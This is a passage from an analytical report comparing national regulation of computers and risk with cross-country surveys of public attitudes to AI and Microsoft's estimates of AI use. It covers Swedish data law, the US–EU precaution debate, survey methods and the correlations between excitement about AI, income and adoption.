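Sweden's licences could have had a wider effect because they covered companies as well as public bodies. *User Needs and Confidentiality in Sweden* (von Brunken, 1979) reports that the Data Inspection Board had received about 20,000 applications by early 1979 and dealt with 18,000, of which 65% went through a simplified procedure. At the average pace since July 1973, the remaining 2,000 would have taken about eight months. Applicants also paid the board by the hour, though for a routine customer register the cost was probably small compared with the price of a 1970s computer.

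Researchers had more reason to complain, since their applications usually belonged to the 35% that received a fuller review. Carl-Gunnar Janson, dean of social sciences at Stockholm University, said the law had already harmed research and expected it to reduce empirical work further. He was defending his own faculty's interests, and von Brunken gives no count of abandoned projects. She found that the further people were from research, the less they worried about the law's effects.

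A better test would compare computer purchases in Sweden with those in Denmark and Norway, which passed similar laws only in 1978. No such study seems to exist. Any lasting effect was probably small, because by 2000 Sweden was well ahead of Germany and France in internet use.

Weak enforcement may be part of the reason. Palme (1998) argued in *Critical Review of the Swedish Data Act* that applying the Act in full would have made almost the whole Swedish part of the internet illegal, since ordinary web pages and messages that name people could count as computerised personal data. The board did not apply it that way. Sweden therefore had one of the world's strictest computer laws on paper while Swedes were taking up the internet faster than most other Europeans.

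### Is Europe cautious and America bold?

The political scientist David Vogel argues that before 1990 the United States was generally stricter than Europe about risk. Many people would explain such laws the other way round, by saying that Europeans fear new technology while Americans take risks. *How the United States Became a Regulatory Laggard*, Vogel's summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, lists American firsts, including the strictest standards for approving medicines in 1962 and the first strict limits on car emissions in 1970. In 1978 the United States also banned non-essential uses of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Since about 1990, Vogel argues, the European Union has taken the lead, with bans on hormones in beef and milk, strict labels for genetically modified food and a carbon trading scheme in 2003.

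In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), a summary in The Regulatory Review of his book of the same name, Vogel gives three causes for the switch. Alarms about health and the environment became louder and more frequent in Europe than in the United States. Politicians in both American parties had supported strict rules, but they split along party lines from the mid-1990s, while conservative parties in Europe often went on supporting such rules. Finally, American agencies increasingly had to prove a risk before they could act, whereas the European Union adopted the precautionary principle, which lets officials restrict a product while its risks are still uncertain.

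Vogel chose prominent cases, which may not be typical. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, instead compiled 2,878 risks from 252 mostly academic publications and drew 100 at random. For each year from 1970 to 2004, a risk scored +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were stricter, and 0 if they were equal or the researchers could not tell. The average over the whole period was −0.02, or 0.04 when they gave less weight to uncertain scores. Neither figure differs significantly from zero.

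| Pattern, 1970–2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift towards greater European strictness | 21 |
| Shift towards greater American strictness | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another complex pattern | 12 |

Between the first and last five years, the average moved towards Europe by 0.12, or by 0.06 with the weights. A change of 0.12 would result if six of the 100 risks switched from stricter American rules to stricter European ones and nothing else changed. The direction agrees with Vogel, but the shift is slight and may be partly an artefact, because the American research team could find old American rules more easily than old European ones. The researchers found no rules on either side for 12 of the risks and counted these as equal.

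Replying to Vogel in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) add that only 5% of the risks switched sides completely. They list cases in which the United States had become the more cautious side, including mad cow disease, fine particles in the air and tobacco. They also dispute one of the causes Vogel gives, the requirement that American agencies weigh the costs and benefits of new rules. Presidents imposed this requirement at least a decade before the change began around 1990, so it explains the change poorly.

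The dispute is partly about which risks should count. In the random sample, a minor sports hazard has the same weight as climate change, and rules are scored as enacted, regardless of what happened to them later. The sample is therefore better evidence of how regulators ordinarily behave. Vogel's cases are probably a better guide to a widely disputed technology, which attracts the alarms and party conflicts he describes.

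Both sides reject the idea that Europeans are cautious by nature and Americans bold. A lasting temperament would not explain the reversal Vogel describes, which took only a few years, and Wiener and colleagues find little overall difference to explain. They attribute the differences that do exist to particular crises and to the people and agencies that dealt with each risk.

### From public demand to law

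The public often wants more regulation than governments provide. In Pinotti's European data, about half of respondents wanted the state to control firms more, but far fewer of the politicians and senior officials did. Even a popular proposal has to reach the political agenda, win over a party, survive lobbying, pass any court review and find an agency to enforce it. If these five stages were independent and the proposal had a 70% chance at each, it would get through all of them about 17% of the time.

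A scandal can improve a proposal's odds at several stages at once. If the chance of passing each of five stages rose to 90%, the proposal would succeed 59% of the time, even if the public wanted the rule no more than before. In 1966 the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén published a satire in which computers take over society, but Sweden's main debate about computers began only about four years later, and the census brought it to a head. Watergate similarly pushed Congress to act. Vogel points to a series of European policy failures that the public blamed on lax rules. The timing of such events is largely accidental, so two countries with equally worried publics can legislate years apart.

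Parties determine whether worry turns into votes in parliament. Swedish critics of computers came from both left and right, so no government could dismiss them as the opposition's supporters. In the United States, according to Vogel, Republican efforts to weaken existing rules after the mid-1990s mostly failed, and so did Democratic efforts to strengthen them. Such deadlock preserves old rules and makes it hard to pass rules for new technologies, whatever voters think. In the European Union, the governments that wanted strict environmental standards gained votes when Sweden, Finland and Austria joined in 1995.

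Courts can strengthen a rule or block it. The German judges were able to create a right that no party in the Bundestag had asked for because the constitution let ordinary citizens bring the case. According to Vogel, American courts have more often required regulators to show strong evidence of harm. Equal public fear in Europe and the United States could therefore lead to a ban in one place and a request for further studies in the other.

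Lobbying works best where a rule would cost a few organisations a lot and benefit each citizen only a little. American companies stood to lose a lot from a privacy law that covered their files, and the Privacy Act did not cover those files. Governments also protect themselves from regulation. In Sweden, registers that the government or parliament had ordered did not need a licence, although the debate had begun with fear of the state's own files. The Data Inspection Board could still supervise these registers.

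In a federal system, a worried public can seek regulation from state legislatures as well as the national one. Hesse passed its data protection law in 1970, more than six years before West Germany had a federal one. Vogel reports that several American states, especially California, copied European rules on consumer and environmental risks when the federal government did not act, and that many global companies adopted the European standards for all their products.

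## What people in different countries say about AI

Public worry about a technology becomes law only through parties, courts and agencies. Researchers have surveyed people in dozens of countries about AI. Most comparisons between countries come from three research groups, which asked different people different questions.

### The main surveys

Ipsos asks online respondents whether they agree with a list of statements, including "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me excited" and the same sentence ending in "nervous", so a person can agree with both. In Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025), respondents instead choose whether they are more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The largest survey, a joint project of the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, is reported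 in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). It mostly used five- or seven-point scales to measure how far people accept AI, how trustworthy they think it is and whether they would rely on its output.

The table shows whom each survey reached. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) describes Pew's methods, and Ipsos (2025) provides the baseline for the 2026 Ipsos results.

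| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | November 2024 to mid-January 2025 | 48,340 adults in 47 countries | Online panels |
| Poushter and colleagues (Pew) | January to April 2025; United States in March and June | 28,333 adults in 24 countries, plus 3,605 and 5,023 in the United States | Telephone in 13 countries, face to face in 10, recruited panels in Australia and the United States |
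| Ipsos, 2025 | 21 March to 4 April 2025 | 23,216 adults in 30 countries | Online |
| Ipsos, 2026 | March to April 2026 | 23,532 adults in 32 countries | Online |

The next table gives the results for ten countries as percentages. The first three columns come from the 2026 Ipsos survey and the last two from the 2025 surveys.

| Country | Excited | Nervous | More benefits than drawbacks | Trust own government to regulate AI (Ipsos) | Trust own country to regulate AI (Pew) |
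|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 83 | 40 | 85 | – | – |
| India | 79 | 63 | 80 | 65 | 89 |
| Indonesia | 76 | 43 | 77 | 76 | 74 |
| South Korea | 74 | 40 | 67 | 46 | 55 |
| Singapore | 61 | 58 | 68 | 81 | – |
| Japan | 47 | 31 | 50 | 32 | 41 |
| Germany | 37 | 41 | 37 | 49 | 70 |
| France | 33 | 49 | 38 | 42 | 47 |
| United States | 33 | 64 | 38 | 31 | 44 |
| Britain | 29 | 62 | 38 | 39 | 57 |

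Writers often quote the contrast between 31% trust in the United States and 81% in Singapore from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field. Both figures come from the Ipsos survey of spring 2025.

### Excited and nervous at once

In India, the share of people who agreed that AI makes them excited and the share who agreed that it makes them nervous add up to 142%, so at least 42% must have agreed with both statements. The same calculation gives a minimum of 23% in China and 19% in both Singapore and Indonesia. In both Germany and Japan, the two shares add up to only 78%, so at least 22% agreed with neither. A low share of excited people can therefore mean worry, as in Britain, or indifference, as in Japan. Across the 32 countries, people under 35 were the most likely to be excited (56%) and the most likely to be nervous (52%).

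Pew also found mixed feelings about AI. Across the 25 countries it surveyed, a median of 42% of people were equally excited and concerned, with higher shares in South Korea (61%) and Japan (55%). Israel had the highest share of mainly excited people, at only 29%.

Between the 2025 and 2026 Ipsos surveys, people's excitement about AI changed more than their nervousness. Excitement rose from 65% to 79% in India and from 69% to 74% in South Korea. It fell from 45% to 37% in Germany, from 37% to 29% in Britain and from 40% to 33% in France. Nervousness changed by two points or less in eight of the nine countries in the table with data for both years, and fell by five points in the ninth, Germany. The average country had about 750 respondents, so random error alone could easily produce a five-point change, such as the fall in American excitement from 38% to 33%.

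In India, nervousness about AI rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, and excitement rose by 14 points a year later. Indians may have changed their minds that quickly, but a change in who answered the survey could also explain the results.

Stanford HAI reports that optimism about AI rose, with the average share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks going from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Ipsos gave 56% for 2025. Stanford's average includes China, which Ipsos left out of its published report, but adding one country to an average of 30 countries cannot explain the three-point difference. The true rise was probably one or two points, and it did not last. Ipsos (2026) found that the share fell in 17 of the 28 countries it surveyed in both 2025 and 2026.

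When Pew Research Center repeated its question in the United States in June 2026, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 50% a year earlier and 37% in 2021. Most of the increase since 2021 came before 2025.

### Nervousness and attitudes to risk

In the ten countries in the table, people tend to be less nervous about AI where Hofstede's scores for uncertainty avoidance are higher. Japan scores 92 and France 86, and 31% of Japanese and 49% of French respondents are nervous about AI. Britain scores only 35 and Singapore 8, but 62% of respondents in Britain and 58% in Singapore are nervous. Across all ten countries the correlation is about −0.6. Ten countries are too few to prove that the relationship is really negative, but the data don't support the idea that nervousness about AI reflects a general dislike of uncertainty, which would produce a positive correlation.

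Low trust in government may help to explain American nervousness about AI, as Ipsos suggests, but this explanation does not hold as a general rule across countries. In 2025, trust was about as low in Japan (32%) as in the United States (31%), but only 29% of Japanese respondents were nervous. Singapore had the highest trust, and 58% of its respondents were nervous.

A shared public debate may explain more. In 2025, more than 60% of people were nervous about AI in each of the five mainly English-speaking countries that Ipsos groups together (the United States, Britain, Canada, Ireland and Australia). These countries have different governments and regulations, but their people read much of the same news and watch the same films. In India, where English-language news is also widespread, 65% were nervous. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation against data on what people read.

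### Jobs and attitudes to automation

People are more worried about what AI will do to their country's job market than to their own job. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 35% expected AI to make their country's job market worse and 31% expected AI to improve it. Only 16% expected AI to make their own job worse, while 38% expected AI to improve it. More than half (56%) thought AI was unlikely to replace their job within five years.

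The two fears should have different effects. Employers have to deal with the relatively few workers who fear for their own jobs. Fear for the job market in general is more likely to influence how people vote.

Countries differ widely on whether AI will create more jobs than it eliminates. Stanford HAI cites a survey by Ipsos and Google in which 67% of Americans and 68% of Canadians expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. In Japan, South Korea, India, Mexico, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, more than 60% expected the reverse. The answers from Japan and South Korea fit older surveys in which people there approved of robots and automation. Both countries are also short of workers because their populations are ageing, so people there have less reason to fear being replaced, whatever they think of machines.

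### Trust in government and attitudes to authority

The results of the two trust surveys in the table are only weakly correlated, although the surveys took place within months of each other and asked about almost the same thing. Ipsos asked whether people trusted the government of their country to regulate AI "responsibly", and Pew asked how much they trusted their country to regulate it "effectively". Across the 21 countries in both surveys, the correlation is about 0.3, and it disappears without India and Indonesia. In Argentina, 61% told Ipsos they trusted their government to do this, and 33% told Pew they trusted their country to. In Canada, the figures were 40% and 64%.

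Some of the disagreement probably comes from the wording. "The government" may make people think of the current prime minister or president, while "the country" also includes courts and regulators. Answers to the broader wording still depend on who is in power. Poushter and colleagues found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI in March 2025, two months after a Republican president took office. In most of the countries surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more trusting. An election could therefore change a country's score even if people's attitudes to authority stayed the same.

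Many answers to surveys about AI may reflect attitudes to other things. In India, 35% of adults told Pew that they had heard nothing about AI, but 89% trusted India to regulate it. At least 24% of Indian adults therefore trusted their country to regulate something they had heard nothing about. The 89% figure is much better evidence of national confidence than of what Indians think about AI rules.

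A separate survey makes Singapore's high score easier to believe. In *Trust as a Strategic Asset* (2025), a report from the Singapore research institute RSIS, residents trusted the national government, local universities and the armed forces to oversee AI, but had little confidence in the United States or China.

### Giving social roles to AI

People's willingness to let a machine act as a doctor or teacher is a more direct test of how they think about authority. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) used answers that a Saudi cultural centre collected online from 30,994 internet users in 35 countries in July and August 2023. Respondents agreed or disagreed with statements such as "I would let myself be diagnosed by an AI generated doctor".

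On average, 76% of respondents would use an AI companion, 61% would discuss a minor mental health problem with a chatbot, 50% would let an AI teacher teach their child and 45% would accept an AI doctor's diagnosis. Countries differed greatly. For example, the share who would accept the AI doctor's diagnosis ranged from 26% to 71%. Willingness was high in Egypt, Saudi Arabia, India and China, and low in France, Sweden and Britain.

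After adjusting for differences in gender, anxiety, loneliness, life satisfaction, optimism and trust in online information, the researchers still found a gap of nearly 30 percentage points between the most and least willing countries. They suggest that people in "tight" cultures, which have strict norms, may find it more natural to hand decisions to a system that follows rules.

However, the researchers did not include tightness in their model, so this is a guess. They controlled mostly for people's moods and outlook, and left out income, education, employment and everything about the country itself, such as how many doctors it has. As they also mention, someone who would wait months for an appointment may accept an AI diagnosis because the alternative is no diagnosis. A fairer test would ask people to choose between an AI doctor today and a human doctor next week.

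Going by the variances in the paper, only about 15% of the lasting differences between respondents, after the controls, are differences between countries. The rest are between people in the same country. People gave these answers less than a year after ChatGPT's release, when few could have had much experience with any of these uses.

### Democracy and acceptance of AI

Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, found that people in more democratic countries accept AI less. They took the average answers for the 47 countries in the Melbourne and KPMG survey and compared them with the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, which runs from 0 to 10. In simplified form, their equation is:

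average attitude = α + β × democracy score + controls + ε

The controls are the share of women, average age, four measures of education, GDP per head, and three measures of AI literacy (knowledge of AI, confidence in using it, and training). The table gives β for each attitude.

| Attitude | β without controls | β with all controls | Standard error with all controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of AI | −0.133 | −0.046 | 0.018 |
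| Perceived trustworthiness of AI | −0.173 | −0.068 | 0.022 |
| Trust in AI | −0.179 | −0.044 | 0.032 |

Without controls, average acceptance of AI is 0.67 points lower in a country that scores five points higher on democracy. With all the controls, the difference is 0.23 points on what the economists describe as a 1-to-7 scale. Differences in age, education, income and AI literacy therefore account for most of the original relationship. The remaining effect on trust is almost the same size as the effect on acceptance, but the estimate is less precise and not statistically significant, so the results do not show that democracy affects acceptance but not trust.

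The survey's 48,340 respondents make each country's average more precise, but they come from only 47 countries. With democracy and ten controls, the model has about four countries for each variable. That leaves little room to add internet access, news coverage of AI or confidence in public services, any of which could account for the remaining effect. The 95% range for acceptance runs from about −0.08 to −0.01, so the true effect could be close to zero. AI literacy is also a doubtful control, because people who like AI may be more willing to train in it. Controlling for it could then remove part of democracy's effect from the estimate.

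The relationship still held without China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and with democracy scores from 2017, before the current boom in AI. The paper also cites a survey of 4,004 people in eight European countries, in which people in flawed democracies had a more positive attitude to AI than those in full democracies, but the two groups did not differ in their trust in AI products.

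Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who are used to unexplained official decisions may object less to unexplained decisions by a machine. A freer press may also report more of AI's failures. They have no data to distinguish between these explanations. Because their result is about countries, concluding from it that individual supporters of democracy dislike AI would be an ecological fallacy.

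### Who answers

Online panels miss people who are offline, which matters most in poorer countries. Suppose 30% of a country's adults are online, and 80% of them are excited about AI, compared with 20% of the rest. The true share for all adults is 38%, but even a perfect survey of those online would give 80%.

The Nigerian results were probably skewed in a similar way. Stanford HAI warns that the Nigerians in the Melbourne and KPMG survey were disproportionately urban and educated. More than 80% of the employees among them reported regular use of AI at work. When Pew interviewed Nigerian adults face to face in early 2025, 32% had heard nothing about AI. Differences between countries remained after Gillespie and colleagues controlled for age and education. But an educated Nigerian who has joined an online panel may be much keener on technology than one who has not, and adjusting for education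 cannot correct for that.

This problem also affects the finding about democracy. Many of the less democratic countries in the sample are poorer, so their panels are probably less typical of the population and more favourable to AI. Controlling for GDP per head would remove only part of this bias.

### How people answer

People in some countries tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them. Subtracting the percentage who are nervous about AI from the percentage who are excited can reduce this effect, since a habit of agreeing should raise both. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, India is 32 points ahead of Japan on excitement, but the difference between excitement and nervousness is +16 in both countries. That difference is +34 in South Korea, −31 in the United States and −33 in Britain, so the gap between South Korea and the other two does not depend on a habit of agreeing.

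The subtraction can go too far, because many Indians may really feel both emotions. Their responses to another Ipsos statement suggest that they do not simply agree with everything. In 2025, 67% of Indians agreed that companies should have to disclose their use of AI in products and services, compared with 79% of Americans. Only Japan had a lower share than India.

Small differences in wording can also change a country's rank. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 30% of Australians thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, the lowest share of any country according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. A few months later, 47% of Australians told Ipsos that AI products had more benefits than "drawbacks", and eight of the other 29 countries had lower shares. "Risks" may suggest disasters, while "drawbacks" can include a chatbot that wastes people's time.

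Translation has the same effect on a larger scale. A translator putting "nervous" into French can choose *nerveux*, which suggests agitation, or *inquiet*, which means worried. Yankouskaya and colleagues used data from a survey whose organisers checked each version by having it translated back into the original language. This catches mistakes in meaning but can miss a difference in strength between two words with the same meaning.

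### Frankness under authoritarian rule

People may also hide their opinions from pollsters in countries where criticizing the government is dangerous. The most sensitive of these questions is whether people trust the government to regulate AI, and the 2025 Ipsos and Pew reports have no Chinese figures for it. Asking whether people approve of AI is less sensitive, but Chinese leaders promote the technology as a national goal, so some respondents may have been reluctant to criticize it.

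A list experiment could measure how many people hide their opinions about AI. Researchers show half the respondents three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I am worried about the government's use of AI". If the averages are 1.5 and 1.9, about 40% agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody has had to admit it. Researchers would then compare that figure with the share who agree when asked directly.

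### Comparisons that hold up

The most reliable contrast is between South Korea and the rich English-speaking countries. On both the Ipsos and Pew questions, South Koreans are among the least worried people, and Americans, Canadians and Australians are among the most worried. Across the 21 countries in both surveys, the two measures of excitement minus worry have a correlation of about 0.5, which is modest but better than the surveys' agreement on trust. The contrast also holds when the survey method is the same. Pew telephoned national samples in both South Korea and Canada, and 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned, compared with 45% of Canadians. Both countries are rich, so the difference isn't just a result of richer societies being more sceptical.

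Comparisons between India or Nigeria and western Europe are much less reliable. Indians are probably less worried than Europeans on average, since only 19% told Pew they were mainly concerned, but another 26% gave no answer. Online surveys find very high enthusiasm, but among connected, mostly urban Indians. Even comparisons between rich countries are unreliable on trust in government. Trust is higher in Germany than in Britain in both the Ipsos and Pew surveys, but Canada is 10 points below Italy in the Ipsos survey and 27 points above it in Pew's.

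Comparing groups within one country avoids most of these problems, because everyone is asked the same questions in the same way. In 19 of Pew's 25 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. In Greece, 51% of the excited group and 16% of the concerned group had this trust. Changes over time within a country are also fairly reliable if the method stays the same, so the growth in American concern since 2021 is better established than the exact gap between Americans and Indians.

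## Whether stated attitudes predict where AI is used

To test whether countries that view AI more favorably also use it more, researchers need a measure of use that does not rely on surveys. Of these measures, Microsoft's AI user share covers the most countries. Misra and colleagues estimated it for 147 economies from the diagnostic data that Windows computers send to Microsoft.

### How Microsoft estimates the share of AI users

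In simplified form, the formula is:

AI user share = share of Windows users who use AI × access to a computer × mobile adjustment

For the first term, Microsoft counts the Windows users who visited any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and its own Copilot. It excludes people who used their computer for less than 90 minutes in a month. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) points out that this threshold applies to all computer use, so someone who visited a chatbot only once may be counted.

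Many users refuse to share diagnostic data. In countries where users agree to share it less often than the global average, Microsoft mixes the country's figure with the worldwide one. For example, if a country's own figure is 40%, the worldwide figure is 20%, and the country's users agree half as often as the global average, Microsoft uses 30%. Misra and colleagues report that refusals are most common in parts of Europe, so the method probably understates differences between European countries.

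The second term scales the number of computers per working-age person to a factor between 0.1 and 1. The third uses web traffic data from the firm StatCounter to add people who use AI on phones. For example, if 30% of a country's Windows users use AI and its computer factor is 0.5, the desktop share is 15%. If phones generate 1.5 times as much web traffic as computers, the mobile share is 22.5%. Adding the two and subtracting the expected overlap of 3.4% (15% × 22.5%) gives 34.1%.

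More than half of that estimate comes from phone use that Microsoft infers rather than observes. The assumed overlap between desktop and phone users is also probably too small, because people who use a chatbot at a desk are more likely than others to use one on a phone. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the final figure slightly too high.

Microsoft estimated that 70.1% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI in the first quarter of 2026, the highest share of any country. Singapore (63.4%), Norway (48.6%), Ireland (48.4%), France (47.8%) and Spain (44.2%) followed, and the United States was 21st. The estimates for the top countries changed little in the second quarter. InfoQuest (2026), a Thai news agency, gives 73.3% for the Emirates and 64.3% for Singapore. According to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), the United States reached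 33.0% and stayed 21st.

### Weak points of the measure

Microsoft has little data on AI use in China. The list of 19 services that Misra and colleagues published includes DeepSeek and Baidu's ERNIE Bot but not Doubao, one of the country's most popular chatbots, made by TikTok's owner ByteDance. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's share of the Chinese market at 89% in late 2025, which is hard to believe in a market with several large competitors. Misra and colleagues also reported that China's AI user share rose from 8% to 20% after DeepSeek released a new model in January 2025, but Microsoft's estimate for early 2026 was only 16.4%. Either nearly a fifth of Chinese users had stopped using AI, or Microsoft's data no longer captured them.

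For 36 of the 147 economies, Microsoft has too little data and uses a regional average. Nigeria, Ghana, Mali and nine other West African countries all have a share of 10.1%, and eight East African countries all have 7.6%, so these figures cannot be used to tell whether Nigerians use AI more than their neighbours. Dividing the averages by internet access also produces absurd results. Misra and colleagues divided the East African average by Uganda's very low rate of internet access, and so list AI use among connected people as 66% in Uganda and 61% in Singapore.

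### Excitement and use compared

A first calculation for the 32 countries in the 2026 Ipsos survey compares the share of people who said AI products excite them with Microsoft's first-quarter figures on AI use. Countries with more excitement tend to use AI less (a correlation of about −0.59). Excitement correlates positively with percentage growth in use since the first half of 2025 (+0.40), but negatively with growth in percentage points (−0.32). For 32 countries, a correlation must exceed about 0.35 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the last could be due to chance.

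The table shows ten of the countries. GDP per head comes from Misra and colleagues.

| Country | Excited (%) | GDP per head ($) | AI user share, first half of 2025 (%) | AI user share, first quarter of 2026 (%) | Gain (points) | Growth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 83 | 12,614 | 15.4 | 16.4 | 1.0 | 6 |
| India | 79 | 2,481 | 14.2 | 17.6 | 3.4 | 24 |
| Indonesia | 76 | 4,876 | 11.7 | 14.1 | 2.4 | 21 |
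| South Korea | 74 | 33,121 | 25.9 | 37.1 | 11.2 | 43 |
| Singapore | 61 | 84,734 | 58.6 | 63.4 | 4.8 | 8 |
| Japan | 47 | 33,767 | 16.7 | 22.5 | 5.8 | 34 |
| Germany | 37 | 54,343 | 26.5 | 31.1 | 4.6 | 17 |
| France | 33 | 44,691 | 40.9 | 47.8 | 6.9 | 17 |
| United States | 33 | 82,769 | 26.3 | 31.3 | 5.0 | 19 |
| Britain | 29 | 49,464 | 36.4 | 42.2 | 5.8 | 16 |

For these ten alone, the correlations have the same signs but are weaker, and removing a single country can change them a great deal.

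| Countries | Excitement and level of use | Excitement and percentage growth | Excitement and growth in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | −0.45 | +0.10 | −0.28 |
| Without South Korea | −0.51 | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Without China | −0.35 | +0.38 | −0.06 |

Only the negative correlation between enthusiasm for AI and the level of use is fairly stable. Enthusiasm correlates positively with growth in use if China is left out and growth is measured in percent, but negatively if South Korea is left out and growth is measured in percentage points.

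Ipsos questioned people online, while Microsoft's figures cover everyone of working age, but this difference explains little of the negative correlation in these ten countries. When Microsoft's figures for the first half of 2025 count only people with internet access, the correlation with excitement moves from −0.43 to −0.41.

Another possible reason is that Ipsos and Microsoft measure different things. Ipsos asks about "products and services using artificial intelligence", which people may take to include maps, translation and film recommendations as well as chatbots. In the same survey, 54% of respondents said that such products had profoundly changed their daily lives in the past three to five years, about three times the share of people worldwide who Microsoft estimates use generative AI.

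### Why the sign changes

The logistic curve explains why the sign can change even if attitudes have no effect at all. With L as the current share of users, K as the ceiling and b as the speed of adoption:

growth in points per year = b × L × (1 − L/K)

percentage growth per year = b × (1 − L/K)

As the share of people using AI (L) rises, its percentage growth falls, but its growth in percentage points rises until L reaches half the ceiling (K). Suppose that two countries both have a K of 80% and a growth rate (b) of 0.25. In the country where 16% of people use AI, the share rises by 3.2 points in a year, or 20%. In the country where 40% use it, the share rises by 5 points, or 12.5%. India and France differ in much the same way.

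Countries where people are more excited about AI mostly have low levels of use, so their use tends to grow quickly in percentage terms but slowly in percentage points. Excitement would therefore correlate positively with percentage growth and negatively with percentage-point growth even if it affected neither. The answer can depend on which of the three meanings of "fastest" is used.

### Allowing for income

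Income explains much of the negative correlation between excitement and use. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between GDP per head and AI user share across all 147 economies. Across the ten countries in the table, the correlation between excitement and the logarithm of GDP per head is −0.72. If both figures held for the 32 countries, income alone would produce a correlation of about −0.60 (0.83 × −0.72), almost the same as the −0.59 in the first calculation.

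A partial correlation compares the parts of excitement and use that income does not predict. Across the ten countries, it is +0.18, compared with −0.45 before allowing for income. Without Singapore, it is −0.31. Neither partial correlation is close to the 0.63 needed for statistical significance with ten countries. Excitement may have a small effect on use in either direction, but there is no sign of a large one in these data.

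### Countries that do not fit

Singapore is the strongest evidence that attitudes predict AI use. It is about as rich as the United States, but its people are nearly twice as excited about AI and twice as likely to use it. A line fitted through the ten countries would predict that about 44% of people use AI in both, but Singapore is almost 20 points above that and the United States is 12 points below. Singapore is a single city, but that explains little of the gap. In Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*, average use is 32.9% in metropolitan counties and 16.2% in rural ones, so even urban Americans use AI far less than Singaporeans.

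Microsoft attributes the United Arab Emirates' lead in AI use partly to trust, citing the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, in which about 67% of people there trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. The government appointed a minister for AI in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and used the technology in public services. By Microsoft's account, the trust came from government policy and from services that worked, so it is not evidence of an older national attitude. Trust in Western Europe was as low as in the United States, yet Norway, Ireland, France and Spain rank directly after Singapore in AI use.

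France is the clearest case against attitudes as a predictor of AI use. The French and the Americans are equally excited about AI, and Americans have nearly twice the income, but the share of people who use AI is one and a half times as high in France. The early investment that Microsoft credits may explain the gap, but some of it could come from errors in the estimate, since many users in France's region refuse to share data.

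China has the most excited respondents in the table and one of the lowest levels of use, but its estimate of use is the least reliable in the table. The China Internet Network Information Center counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population, more than double Microsoft's figure for that half-year. Using the Chinese figure in place of Microsoft's for early 2026 would weaken the ten-country correlation between excitement and use from −0.45 to −0.29. The official count also has problems, because it covers a different age range and the government promotes AI as a national goal. Still, Microsoft recorded almost no growth in China in a quarter when use rose nearly everywhere else, which is hard to explain.

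### Better models in Korean and Japanese

South Korea fits the idea that excitement about AI encourages its use, except for the timing. In the spring of 2025, when 69% of South Koreans told Ipsos that AI excited them, Microsoft ranked the country only 25th, behind Hungary and Poland. Use then rose by 4.8 points in the second half of 2025 and by 6.4 in the first quarter of 2026. Nam (2026), in *[Graphic News] S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* reports that use reached 40.6% in the second quarter. Excitement rose by only five points between the two Ipsos surveys, so a change in attitudes is unlikely to have caused the growth in use.

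Microsoft's explanation is that chatbots became good at Korean. On a test based on South Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5, then the best model available to free ChatGPT users, scored 16. GPT-4o, which all users could get by April 2025, scored 75, and GPT-5, released that August, scored 100. A chatbot that scores 16 is of little use for drafting a letter or checking a contract in Korean, even to someone who likes the idea of AI.

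AI use in Japan also rose as models improved in Japanese. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 70% of questions correctly in English and 50% in Japanese. GPT-4o narrowed the gap to 9 points. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English. The share of people in Japan who use AI rose from 16.7% in the first half of 2025 to 22.5% in early 2026 and 24.7% in the second quarter. Japanese developers also uploaded 129% more code changes to GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing software, than a year earlier, compared with 78% more worldwide.

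The evidence relies on timing, and other events in the same months may also have increased use. In April 2025, ChatGPT images in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli spread across Korean social media and brought in many first-time users. The South Korean government set up a national AI strategy committee in September. The new models were also better in English. English-speaking countries are a useful comparison because they got the other improvements but had little to gain from better language support. Between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, use grew by 43% in South Korea and 34% in Japan, compared with 19% in the United States and 16% in Britain.

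Better language support does not raise use everywhere. Swahili is one of the 14 languages in which Microsoft charts model performance, but use in Kenya, where many people speak it, grew by only about 11% from a very low base. Kenyans still need a device and a connection. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in its conclusion, because it sells AI products and is a major investor in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

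Attitudes could still affect how a country responds to a better product. South Korea and Japan got better AI models at about the same time, and use rose by 11.2 points in South Korea but 5.8 in Japan, where people are much less excited about AI. However, South Korea started from a higher level, and the two countries' percentage increases were much closer.

### Enthusiasts within a country

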